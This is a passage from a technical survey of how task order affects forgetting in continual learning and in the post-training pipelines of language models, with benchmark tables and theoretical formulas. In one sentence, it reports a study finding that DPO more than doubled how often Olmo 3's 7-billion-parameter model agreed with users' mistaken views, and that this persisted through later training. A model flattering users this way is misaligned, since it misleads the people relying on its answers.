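The Hessian H_A and the gradient g_B are computed on a model trained only on A. When A's gradient is close to zero, one step of size η on B raises A's loss by about ½η²c(A, B). A short distance therefore means that the first step on B raises A's loss only slightly. The distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A.

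The table shows how much the longest path changed average forgetting, so negative numbers mean less forgetting. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Images | Task sets | Longest path vs shortest | Longest path vs random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patterns | 17 | −0.065* | −0.021 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | −0.098* | −0.053* |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | −0.105* | −0.043 |
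| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 18 | −0.035* | −0.026 |

The longest path beat the shortest on every dataset, which was the opposite of what they had expected. It beat a random order significantly only on the digits. (Their text gives the CIFAR-10 difference between the longest and shortest paths as 0.011, but 0.105 agrees with their other CIFAR-10 figures.)

Bell and Lawrence suggest that a long path keeps neighbouring tasks dissimilar, which reduces their overlap inside the network, but they did not test this. The distance also describes only the first training step on a new task, while they trained their networks for 1,000 or 3,000 passes over each task's data. The effect was smaller with the ten-task sequences from CIFAR-100 than with the five-task sequences from CIFAR-10, but sequence length may not be the cause, because the two datasets also contain different images.

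### Reversing seven tasks in multimodal models

Guo, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-CTBench*, tested models that take both images and text. Their forward order was text-only mathematics, questions about art, mathematics with images, economics, medicine, reading text in images, and science. They also ran the reverse order. The table shows the final average score after sequential SFT on three small open models. The last column averages the size of the change on each task, ignoring its direction.

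| Model | Forward order | Reverse order | Gap in the average | Average gap per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.6 | 34.4 | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.7 | 59.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 39.6 | 43.1 | 3.4 | 9.4 |

LLaVA's average barely changed with task order because its gains and losses on individual tasks largely cancelled out. It scored 73.7 in science when science came last and 44.7 when it came first, and 70.0 in text-only mathematics when that came last and 52.2 when it came first. The largest change on any task was in InternVL's text-only mathematics score, which was 46.6 in the forward order and 86.5 in the reverse.

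As in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the middle task's score depended on which tasks came after it. Economics was fourth in both orders, but LLaVA scored 29.8 on it when medicine, text reading and science followed, and 51.4 when the two mathematics tasks and art followed.

Guo and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on Qwen, but only in the forward order. The average loss on earlier tasks was 6.3 points with SFT and 1.9 with GRPO. But the model learned less with GRPO, and its final average was 46.8, compared with 55.9 with SFT. Without the penalty that keeps GRPO close to a reference model, here the model saved after the previous task, GRPO's average loss on earlier tasks rose to 10.7 points.

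Training on each task with one pass of SFT and then three of GRPO gave the highest final average, 59.7, but this combination also trained for longer than GRPO alone, which made a single pass. Guo and colleagues report two figures for the combination's forgetting, 1.2 and 2.35 points, and the scores on individual tasks support 2.35. Less forgetting would probably mean a smaller order gap, but these results can't confirm that because the GRPO models were never trained in the reverse order.

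### Rankings that change with the order

Task order can change which method scores best on a benchmark. Guo and colleagues tested nine variants of continual learning methods in both orders. The table shows each variant's final average on Qwen, with its rank among the nine in brackets.

| Method | Forward order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential SFT | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| DER | 62.3 (1) | 63.8 (1) |
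| EWC | 62.0 (2) | 56.0 (7) |
| MAS | 61.2 (3) | 59.6 (3) |
| LwF | 59.6 (4) | 57.7 (5) |
| MagMaX | 59.3 (5) | 61.0 (2) |
| L2P | 58.7 (6) | 57.4 (6) |
| Experience replay | 57.4 (7) | 58.5 (4) |
| Freezing, "last" variant | 53.5 (8) | 55.8 (8) |
| Freezing, "init" variant | 51.5 (9) | 51.4 (9) |

EWC, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, fell from second place to seventh when the task order was reversed. It beat plain SFT by 4.3 points in the forward order and lost to it by 3.7 in the reverse, with most of the difference coming from economics and text reading. Six of the nine variants beat plain SFT in the forward order, but only two did in the reverse: DER, which replays stored examples from earlier tasks, and MagMaX, which merges the weights of models saved along the way. A paper that tested only the forward order could reasonably have recommended EWC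 for this model.

The ranking changed less on LLaVA than on Qwen. On LLaVA, DER, experience replay and the two freezing variants took the top four places in both orders, and no other method came within 3 points of them. (The published forward average for one freezing variant is 52.1, but its seven scores average 47.4, which puts it third.) On Qwen, the methods in second to seventh place were within 5 points of one another in both orders, so a modest order effect changed their ranking.

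Some of that rearrangement may be noise. Guo and colleagues list two results for sequential SFT on Qwen in the forward order, 57.7 in one comparison and 55.9 in another. If both runs used the same settings, repeating a run can change the average by about as much as reversing the tasks did for this model. EWC's 6-point drop is less likely to be noise, although Guo and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different seeds.

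### All six orders of three tasks

In its six-order experiment, *TRACE* trained Llama-3-8B with a new method for reducing forgetting, which is unrelated to the older eight-task benchmark of the same name. The method makes one short trial run on each task to find the 5% of parameters that matter most for it, then updates only those parameters during the main training.

| Training order | Mathematics | Code | Medicine | Average |
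|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine → code → mathematics | 63.8 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| Code → medicine → mathematics | 61.1 | 53.7 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Mathematics → medicine → code | 58.0 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Mathematics → code → medicine | 47.4 | 52.4 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Medicine → mathematics → code | 46.9 | 51.2 | 62.0 | 53.4 |
| Code → mathematics → medicine | 49.3 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 53.0 |

Average scores ranged from 53.0 to 62.3 across task orders, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The two best orders both ended with mathematics. Mathematics scores varied by 17 points, code scores by 13, and medicine scores by less than 4.

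*TRACE* describes the method as robust to task order because every order beat the baselines. The best baseline on this model averaged 46.3, which is 6.7 points below the method's worst order. But the baselines were trained only in the order mathematics, medicine, code. Yu and colleagues found a large order gap with plain SFT, so a baseline might have come much closer in a different order. A fair comparison would run the baselines in all six orders too.

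The 9-point range is also larger than the differences of about 5 points that the paper uses to choose the method's settings. The paper tested these settings only in the order mathematics, medicine, code. In that order, a second version of the method, which chooses its parameters differently, averaged 63.3 instead of 58.1. Lengthening the first version's trial run from one pass over the data to three lowered its average from 58.1 to 52.9.

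These six results also show that testing only one order and its reverse can be misleading. The order mathematics, medicine, code averaged 58.1 and its reverse averaged 58.9, a gap of less than 1 point. The order medicine, mathematics, code differed from its reverse by only 0.3 points, but mathematics, code, medicine differed from its reverse by 8.7. Two of the three possible tests would therefore have made the method look almost insensitive to order.

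### Why separate adapters make order matter less

Some systems seem nearly insensitive to task order. In *On Token's Dilemma*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on CoIN, a benchmark of eight tasks with images, in the standard order, the reverse order and alphabetical order. The final averages were 57.0, 56.7 and 56.4, and backward transfer stayed between −4.7 and −4.9. For comparison, changing the wording of the training instructions moved the average by up to 0.3 points.

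Their system adds 16 small LoRA adapters for each new task and freezes all the older ones, so later training cannot overwrite what an old adapter has learned. A router scores each token against all the adapters and sends it to the highest-scoring ones. Forgetting can still happen because, after training on a new task, the router may send tokens from an earlier task to new adapters that were never trained on the earlier task.

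Freezing the old adapters and adding new ones for each task was not enough without further protection, giving a final average of 49.7 and a backward transfer of −16.7. A single LoRA adapter trained on all eight tasks in turn did worse, with an average of 41.8 and a backward transfer of −23.1. Zhao and colleagues traced much of the problem to ambiguous tokens, which the router scored about equally for old and new adapters. Training the new adapters on these tokens taught the model little and encouraged the router to send material from old tasks to the wrong adapters. Their method sends ambiguous tokens only to the old adapters during training and adds penalties that push the router to separate old material from new.

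They credit this protection for the method's insensitivity to order. They did not run the simpler systems in other orders, so the results do not show how much of this comes from the separate adapters and how much from the protected router. They also report only averages for the different orders, and LLaVA's results on Guo and colleagues' benchmark show that a stable average can hide large changes on single tasks, though low average forgetting leaves less room for such changes.

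Task order should not affect results at all if no part of the system depends on earlier tasks. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simple system like this, called PureLoRA, in *Beyond Routing Saturation*. It trains one adapter per task, each from the same frozen model with the other adapters switched off. It also uses a frozen network to extract features from each task's training images and instructions, and stores the average for each. When a question arrives, the system compares it with these averages and mixes the adapters according to the similarity.

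An adapter trained this way would be the same whether its task came first or last, apart from random variation between runs. The stored averages don't depend on the order either. The design alone therefore implies that the order gap after the final task should be zero apart from noise.

Sharing a single component between tasks makes results depend on order again. Yi and colleagues tested DISCO, another system with separate adapters, on a sequence of 34 tasks. DISCO normally keeps training its projector, a component shared by all tasks that converts image features into input for the language model. The final average was 47.1 with this training and 50.3 with the projector frozen. The first ten tasks lost 5.7 points on average, the last four lost 1.4, and the final task was essentially unchanged. Every later task changed the projector, so the early adapters received image features that differed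 from the ones they had trained on.

With separate adapters, storage grows with each task, and the system has to work out which task a question belongs to. On the 34-task benchmark, PureLoRA gave the most weight to the correct adapter 83.8% of the time and scored 54.6, compared with 60.0 when Yi and colleagues told it the correct task. On two shorter benchmarks, with six and ten tasks, it picked the correct adapter about 99% of the time. Yi and colleagues argue that many benchmarks, including CoIN, make choosing the adapter too easy because the wording of an instruction often reveals which dataset it came from. The small order effect that Zhao and colleagues found on CoIN may therefore be partly due to how easy its tasks are to tell apart.

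### How many orders a test needs

Studies that use sequences of eight tasks often compromise by testing three fixed orders. Zhao and colleagues did this on CoIN, and *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* did so on the older TRACE benchmark. Fixed orders make methods easier to compare, and three orders of eight tasks already take 24 rounds of training per method.

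The choice of orders matters as much as their number. The three orders tested on the TRACE benchmark all end with the same task, so they come from only the eighth of possible orders that end that way. In the same paper, fine-tuning one pretrained model with LoRA on each of the eight tasks separately reduced its school mathematics performance by markedly different amounts. The last task could therefore be important, because a damaging task may do more visible harm at the end of a sequence, where no later training can repair it.

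Testing three random task orders gives little information about the worst case. The chance that at least one of them is among the worst 10% of all orders is only 27%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 random orders.

A few orders can give more information about the typical spread if their results are very close together. The standard deviation of Zhao and colleagues' three averages is 0.3 points. If the orders were random and the results normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the spread across all orders would reach up to about 1.9 points, half the 3.8 points in the *TRACE* experiment. But the three orders were not random, and two were each other's reverse, which can be a weak test, as the six-order results show. Their result is good evidence that the method is less sensitive to order than most, but it does not establish that the effect is negligible in every order.

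For most recent language models, it is still unclear whether results vary more across task orders than across seeds. Bell and Lawrence found that they did for their small image networks. Guo and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and *TRACE* report one result per order, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of order from that of seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds gives a rough idea of the possible noise. If each of the three *TRACE* scores varied independently by that much, the averages of six runs in the *same* order would typically span about 6 points. The observed range was 9, so order probably contributed, but six runs are too few to be sure. Changes of 30 or 40 points on a single task, such as LLaVA's in science and InternVL's in mathematics, are much harder to attribute to noise.

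## Which task order forgets least?

In simple mathematical models and small image networks, the best orders usually put the task least like the others first and the most typical task last, with dissimilar tasks next to each other. These rules can fail when the tasks have little in common or when training on each task is short. Experiments on language models have tested other rules, such as putting easy tasks first, with mixed results.

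### One outlier, or two kinds of task

In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) derived exact formulas for a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Each task has its own best set of weights, and the dissimilarity of two tasks is the squared distance between their best weights. The model has p weights and sees n examples per task, with p larger than n, so many settings of the weights fit a task's examples perfectly. Training moves the model to the nearest of these settings. On average, ignoring noise, a share r = 1 − n/p of the squared distance to the task's best weights remains after training.

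Forgetting here is the backward-transfer formula applied to errors instead of accuracies, so a positive value means that the model forgot. If two tasks are d places apart and m tasks follow the later one, their dissimilarity contributes to forgetting with the weight

$$\text{weight} = (1-r)\left(r^{m} + r^{m+d} - r^{d}\right)$$

If all the tasks' best weights have the same length, order affects the formula only through the coefficient on each pair of tasks' dissimilarity. This coefficient is smallest for pairs that are early and close together, so the most dissimilar tasks should go in those positions.

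Suppose five of six tasks are identical, the sixth is an outlier, and the model has twice as many weights as each task has examples, so r = 0.5. The part of forgetting that depends on the outlier's position is the sum of the bracketed terms for the five pairs that include the outlier.

| Position of the outlier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative forgetting | 1.13 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.34 | 2.53 | 5.00 |

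Lin and colleagues proved that the best position for a single outlier task is always between second and halfway through the sequence. This position moves earlier as the model grows relative to the data. They also studied sequences with equal numbers of two kinds of task, X and Y. For four and six tasks, alternating the two kinds forgets least. With r = 0.5 and four tasks, the same sum is 2.13 for XYXY, 2.25 for XYYX, and 2.63 for XXYY.

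Putting the outlier second causes less forgetting than putting it first, partly because of how the formula defines forgetting. A dissimilar first task leaves the model further from the second task's best weights, so the model finishes training on the second task with a higher error and has less to forget afterwards. The final average error includes that higher error and is lowest when the outlier comes first. The order that causes the least forgetting therefore does not always produce the best final model.

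Lin and colleagues checked both patterns with small networks trained on handwritten digits, using three seeds. In all three set-ups with six tasks, the networks forgot least when the outlier task came in the first half. For four tasks of two kinds, alternating between the kinds led to the least forgetting.

### A formula for the final error

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, studied the total error on all tasks after training on the last one. In their model, a "teacher" generates the data from a few random hidden factors. Each task has one matrix that turns these factors into inputs and another that turns them into targets. The "student" is a linear network that trains on each task until its error stops falling.

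Two tasks have similar inputs if their input matrices are correlated, with 1 meaning the same inputs and 0 meaning unrelated ones. Let C_in be the table of input similarities between every pair of tasks, with the tasks listed in training order, and C_out the same table for targets. When the inputs have many more dimensions than there are hidden factors, the average final error is

$$\epsilon = \left\lVert C_{out}^{1/2}\left(I - (I + U)^{-1}C_{in}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

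Here I is the identity matrix, the double bars with the square denote the sum of the squares of all the entries, and U is a copy of C_in that keeps only the entries above the diagonal, which describe the effect of a later task on an earlier one. If the formula used only the full tables, reordering the tasks would rearrange the rows and columns without changing the result. U makes the order matter because the diagonal always separates earlier tasks from later ones, and a new order moves each pair's similarity to a different place relative to the diagonal.

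When all tasks have identical targets, the formula reduces to simple arithmetic. The student's prediction on each task can be expressed as a fraction of the correct one, so it starts at 0 and should end at 1. Training on a task brings its prediction to 1 and changes every other prediction by that correction times the similarity between the two tasks. The final error is the sum of the predictions' squared distances from 1.

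Suppose tasks A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and task C has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. In the order A, C, B, training on A corrects a shortfall of 1, so the predictions for A, B and C become 1, 0.8 and 0.2. Training on C then corrects a shortfall of 0.8, which adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the other two predictions and brings A to 1.16 and B to 0.96. Training on B corrects a shortfall of only 0.04, which adds 0.032 to A and 0.008 to C. The table gives the predictions for A, B and C, in that order, after each round.

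| Training order | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.16, 0.96, 1 | 1.192, 1, 1.008 | 0.192² + 0.008² = 0.037 |
| C, A, B | 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 1, 0.84, 1.16 | 1.128, 1, 1.192 | 0.128² + 0.192² = 0.053 |
| A, B, C | 1, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.16, 1, 0.24 | 1.312, 1.152, 1 | 0.312² + 0.152² = 0.120 |

An untrained student has an error of 3, so every order removes at least 96% of the error. But the worst order leaves more than three times as much error as the best. A and B are interchangeable, so the other three orders give the same totals.

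All the remaining error comes from overshooting, because later rounds keep pushing up predictions that were already correct. The last round does the least damage when the student already does well on that round's task. In the order A, C, B, the student has reached 0.96 on B before training on B. In the order A, B, C, it has reached only 0.24 on C before training on C, so the last round makes a large correction that disturbs both earlier tasks.

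With only two tasks, the formula gives the same total error in either order, because the only similarity involved is the same in both directions. The model can therefore explain why order matters for three or more tasks, but not which of two tasks should come first.

### The typicality and path rules

To find general rules, Li and Hiratani started with tasks that were all equally similar and calculated how a small change in the similarity of one pair affects the final error. The effect depends on the pair's position in the task order. For seven tasks with an average similarity of 0.3, making the first two tasks more alike raises the error, while making the first and last more alike lowers it.

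The effect has two parts. One depends on how early the pair comes in the sequence and favours dissimilar tasks early and similar tasks late. This leads to the typicality rule, which orders tasks by their total similarity to all the others, from lowest to highest. The other part depends on how far apart the two tasks are in the sequence and usually favours dissimilar neighbours. This leads to the path rule, which treats dissimilarity as a distance and chooses the order with the longest total path, as Bell and Lawrence had found to work in their image experiments.

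In the three-task example, A and B each have a total similarity of 1.0 and C has 0.4, so the typicality rule puts C first and picks the second-best order, C, A, B. The path rule picks the best order, A, C, B, which has a length of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 if distance is 1 minus similarity. The other two orders both have a length of 1.0, so the path rule ranks them equally, while the typicality rule correctly ranks C, A, B above A, B, C.

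Order matters more in longer sequences. Li and Hiratani calculated the error for all 120 orders of five tasks arranged in a chain, where tasks are less similar the farther apart they are. Training along the chain from A to E was among the worst orders. The order A, E, C, D, B was among the best. It trains on the two ends first and leaves the more typical tasks for later. The best order's error was about one-seventh of the worst's.

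Both rules are approximations, and they weaken when tasks are dissimilar on average or few in number. In simulations with random task similarities, the typicality rule beat random orders when the average similarity was high but not when it was low. The path rule requires a negative coefficient, whose size determines the strength of the effect. At an average similarity of 0.3, the formula gives a coefficient of −0.62 for seven tasks but only −0.01 for three. At an average similarity of 0.1, the coefficient is positive for both, so that part of the error is lower when neighbouring tasks are similar. The derivation also assumes that the number of tasks is small compared with the ratio of input dimensions to hidden factors, which was 100 in the simulations.

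### Measuring similarity in real networks

Real tasks do not come with a table of similarities. Li and Hiratani estimated one from zero-shot transfer, which is how well a network trained on one task does on another without further training. They trained a separate network on each task and measured its loss on every other task. They then divided that loss by the loss on the same task with shuffled labels, which represents chance. The similarity of A and B is

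$$\rho_{AB} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{loss on B after training on A}}{\text{chance loss on B}}} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{loss on A after training on B}}{\text{chance loss on A}}}\right)$$

For example, if the two ratios were 0.49 and 0.64, the similarity would be 1 − (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.25. It would be about 0 if neither network did better than chance on the other's task.

They used this measure on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). For each dataset, they made 100 random sets of five tasks, and in each task a small network learned to tell two classes apart. On all three datasets, both rules gave higher final average accuracy than their opposites and than the average of 30 random orders. The typicality rule did slightly better than the path rule. Li and Hiratani plot the gains against average similarity but do not tabulate them, so the direction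 of the effect is clearer than its size. On CIFAR-100, the typicality rule's advantage over the reverse order grew as the number of tasks increased from three to seven.

This method needs only one training run per task, far fewer than testing every order, but the developer must have all the tasks in advance. It also averages the two directions of transfer, so it can't represent a case where training on task A harms performance on task B but training on B leaves performance on A intact.

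### When dissimilar neighbours are the wrong choice

A simpler way to keep neighbours dissimilar is to choose the next task during training. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) tested a greedy rule that trains next on the remaining task with the highest current error. In the three-task example, a student that has trained on A is 0.8 short on C and 0.2 short on B, so the rule picks C, which gives the best order. The rule needs no training beyond the sequence. On 50 tasks made from CIFAR-100, it beat random orders, and it worked equally well when they estimated the errors from 1% of the data.

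But Tsipory and colleagues also proved that the greedy rule can fail badly. They studied linear tasks that a single set of weights can solve perfectly, with the loss scaled so that it could not exceed 1. For some task sequences, the greedy order's final average loss stays close to 1/8 however many tasks there are, while the expected loss under random orders falls towards zero as the number of tasks grows. Allowing the greedy rule to return to earlier tasks removes this failure, as does switching to random order once the updates become small. The sequences were built to make the greedy rule fail, so they show that it has no guarantee, but they don't show that it often fails on ordinary data.

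They also explain why some earlier studies favoured placing similar tasks next to each other. Several of those studies trained a separate model for each task, so nothing could be forgotten and the studies measured only how much one task helped the next. Placing similar tasks together also helps if the model has to perform well during the sequence, because each new task resembles what it has just learned.

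Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) provide more direct evidence against the path rule in *Formalizing Forgetting*. They trained small networks on six tasks, two of which had the same classes or the same scrambling of pixels but different images. They kept one of these two tasks first and moved the other from second place to fourth and then sixth. Each figure is the average over five seeds.

| Places between the twins | Digits: final accuracy | Digits: backward transfer | CIFAR-100: final accuracy | CIFAR-100: backward transfer |
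|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adjacent) | 75.4 | 5.9 | 23.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 74.2 | 5.8 | 23.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 5.3 | 21.7 | −0.5 |

Keeping the twins together improved accuracy, but by less than 2 points, probably because training was very short. The networks trained once on 2,000 examples per task in batches of 128, or about 16 updates. Backward transfer was mostly positive, so later rounds were still improving earlier tasks, and twin tasks in a row probably worked like one longer round. Lin and colleagues and Li and Hiratani assumed that each task trains to completion, which leaves less to gain from a repeat.

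Cao and colleagues also derived an upper limit on forgetting. If each task has enough data, the limit is lower when similar tasks are spread out; otherwise, it is lower when they are kept together. The threshold for enough data is only a rough guide, because it includes a factor of 4 that comes from the inequalities in the proof, not from training.

### Easy tasks first, and tests on language models

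The more familiar advice to start with easy tasks, as in curriculum learning, addresses a different problem. Li and Hiratani point out that research on curricula mostly uses easy tasks as steps towards one difficult task, and success on the easy tasks is not the goal. In continual learning, the model has to do well on every task, so it must still be able to do an easy first task after training on all the later ones. Similarity and difficulty are also separate properties, since the task least like the others may be the easiest or the hardest.

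The evidence that easy-to-hard order helps language models is mixed even in pretraining, where researchers have studied it more. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, sorted the same text by measures such as the variety of its verbs. Small models trained more stably with simpler text first than with random order, and reversing the order lost much of the gain in accuracy. The differences in stability were smaller at 410 million parameters. Sorting also changed which sources the models saw early and late, so simplicity may not be the cause.

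In *GRID*, Tiwari, Pal and colleagues (2025) compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed sequences of 15 text tasks on pretrained models. They used prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains a short series of vectors placed before the input. The model can still forget, because at test time it receives prompts from many tasks and no label identifying the question's task. The table gives backward transfer on a scale where −1 is the worst possible.

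| Model | Method | Easy to hard | Hard to easy | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | GRID | −0.48 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
| Qwen-3-4B | SHLPT | −0.60 | −0.56 | −0.77 |
| Qwen-3-4B | ProgPrompt | −0.70 | −0.73 | −0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | GRID | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | SHLPT | −0.59 | −0.57 | −0.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | ProgPrompt | −0.68 | −0.72 | −0.68 |

Two of the three methods forgot less with hard tasks first, and ProgPrompt forgot slightly more. Two T5 models, which have a different design, showed the same pattern. Tiwari and colleagues report one figure per sequence and only one sequence for each kind of order, so the differences could come from the particular tasks at the end rather than from difficulty. The results do not support putting easy tasks first to reduce forgetting, but they are too few to establish that putting hard tasks first reduces it.

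In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose a task order by measuring interference between subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics, code, general questions and creative writing. Automatic checks scored the first three, and another language model judged the creative writing. To measure interference, they first trained the original model on each subject separately and tested it on all four.

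| Training | Mathematics | General questions | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| Code only | 55.1 | 40.1 | 36.1 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics only | 56.9 | 37.9 | 29.9 | 74.2 |
| General questions only | 55.1 | 51.3 | 30.5 | 63.0 |
| Writing only | 56.0 | 42.0 | 30.1 | 78.3 |

Interference between subjects runs mostly one way. Training on general questions lowers the writing score by 11 points, but training on writing barely changes the general-question score, so writing should come after general questions. Mathematics training lowers the general-question score by nearly 4 points, so general questions should come after mathematics. To forecast the result of each order, Li and colleagues assumed that one subject's effect on another is the same at every point in the sequence, and that training on a subject always brings its score to the same level. With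 these assumptions, they needed only four training runs to rank all 24 orders. The best order in the forecast was code, mathematics, general questions, then writing.

That order scored 60.4 on mathematics, 52.2 on general questions, 35.4 on code and 84.2 on writing, compared with 54.8, 48.8, 32.1 and 83.0 for training on all four subjects mixed together. Two of the other orders they trained scored only 39.0 and 36.3 on general questions. They trained four of the 24 possible orders, so a better one may exist. The result is still encouraging for planning from whole training runs, whereas Sweeney's gradient-based forecasts lost accuracy within 50 steps. This planning relies on one-way interference, which a symmetrical measure of similarity would average out, so the result does not test the typicality or path rule. Li and Hiratani list language models among the areas where their rules still need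 testing.

All these methods treat the tasks as equally important, but a developer may care more about some than others. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) describes four rounds of fine-tuning for customer support, in one order and its reverse. When classifying customers' intentions came first, fine-tuning all the model's weights on the later tasks cut its score on that task from 99.5 to 25.9. When that task came last, the model scored 98.9. In the reversed order, writing chatbot replies came first, and the model scored 27.4 on it, compared with 42.3 for a model trained on that task alone. If one task matters much more than the rest, putting it last is safer than following any rule based on similarity.

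## In what order do developers train released models?

Six of the seven recent pipelines compared below begin with SFT, and all seven use reinforcement learning later. They differ mainly in where they put preference training and whether they train the model on subjects one after another or together. Developers mostly defend their order with arguments or by pointing to side effects they noticed during training. Few trained the same model in two orders, and those who did reported almost no figures.

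### How the standard recipe grew

The older recipe has two stages, SFT and then preference training. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, still recommends running SFT on some of the preferred answers and then starting DPO from the resulting model. OpenAI says that a model that already favours the right answers needs smaller updates during DPO, which makes training faster and more stable. This does not follow from the DPO loss alone, which starts at the same value for every pair when the SFT model is the reference. OpenAI's worked example goes straight to DPO, so it does not test the advice.

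*Tulu 3* made RLVR the third stage, after SFT and DPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopted the same three stages for another family of open models. Some of the answers in its DPO data came from the paper's own SFT models, so those models had to be trained before DPO could begin.

*Olmo 3* (2025) kept DPO as the middle stage. Earlier recipes mostly used preference training to bring answers closer to human tastes, but Olmo 3's developers used it to improve reasoning beyond what SFT could achieve, by pairing each answer with a clearly worse one. The order stayed the same even though DPO's purpose changed, which suggests that custom played a part.

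Behavior learned in the middle stage can remain after the final one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model agreed with users' mistaken views. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the increase persisted through RLVR.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, sorts open reasoning models into three groups. Some go through SFT and then reinforcement learning, others are trained only to imitate a teacher model's reasoning, and the rest are made by merging the weights of finished models. Commercial pipelines can be more complicated. Lambert, first author of *Tulu 3*, says in *Q&A 3* that they have a "shocking number of stages", with branches that split off and merge again.

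### Seven recent pipelines

Several of these pipelines include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model, trained on comparisons between answers, scores the model's answers. The reward is therefore a learned estimate of quality rather than an automatic check.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), come from the chip company NVIDIA. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a recipe that Amazon researchers applied to an open base model with 106 billion parameters. The other reports cover models with about 250 billion parameters (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026), 30 billion (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026) and 1 billion (*Limite 1B*, 2026).

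In the table, "tested" means the developers tried another order, "argued" means they gave a reason, and "customary" means they followed common practice. Stages without a named method use reinforcement learning.

| Pipeline | Order of stages | Basis for the order |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | SFT → DPO → RLVR | Customary |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | SFT → RLHF → instruction following → mathematics → code → software engineering | Partly tested, without figures |
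| Nemotron-Cascade 2, by Yang and colleagues | SFT → instruction following → mixed subjects → on-policy distillation → RLHF → long documents → code → software engineering | Argued from side effects of each stage |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | SFT → mixed subjects → twelve specialists in parallel → on-policy distillation into one model | Customary for the first two stages |
| Rufus-Air, by Chang and colleagues | SFT → reasoning → code → instruction following → general, coding and search agents → RLHF | Argued, with one partial test |
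| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | SFT → on-policy distillation → one stage that combines reasoning, agent tasks and RLHF | Customary in starting with SFT |
| *Limite 1B* | Distillation from a teacher → alternating reinforcement learning and short SFT → final reinforcement learning | Argued from unstable training runs |

### Training on one subject at a time

The two NVIDIA pipelines give most subjects their own stage of reinforcement learning, an approach their developers named Cascade RL. Yang and colleagues say this lets developers tune the settings for each subject and wastes less computing time, because answers to similar prompts take similar amounts of time to write and check. All these stages use GRPO, so swapping mathematics and code would change the task order. Moving RLHF would change the stage order because it has a different purpose.

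The first version went from general subjects to specialised ones, so that generic habits would not overwrite specialist skills. The table follows its 8-billion-parameter model, in the variant that can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to open-ended questions, and IFEval checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as word limits. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

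| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Code | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

RLHF caused the only large drop, lowering the IFEval score by 20.7 points. Training on instruction following then raised that score above its level before RLHF, but lowered the ArenaHard score by 2.1 points. In the two stages after that, no score in the table fell by more than 1.4 points.

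The developers argue that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT because the model writes its own training answers. Useful old behaviour keeps appearing in those answers and being rewarded, whereas in SFT the old examples disappear. The rewards for different subjects also overlap, since less repetition, for example, helps with all of them. But the prompts from earlier subjects disappear in reinforcement learning too, so the argument applies only to behaviour that the new prompts still elicit. The drop on IFEval fits this limit. The RLHF prompts resembled IFEval's, but the reward model gave higher scores to qualities that people like, which can conflict with exact constraints. The developers also kept mathematics prompts out of RLHF because including them in early experiments had lowered AIME scores by 2%.

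Guo and colleagues also found that multimodal models forgot less when trained with GRPO than with SFT, but the GRPO models learned less too.

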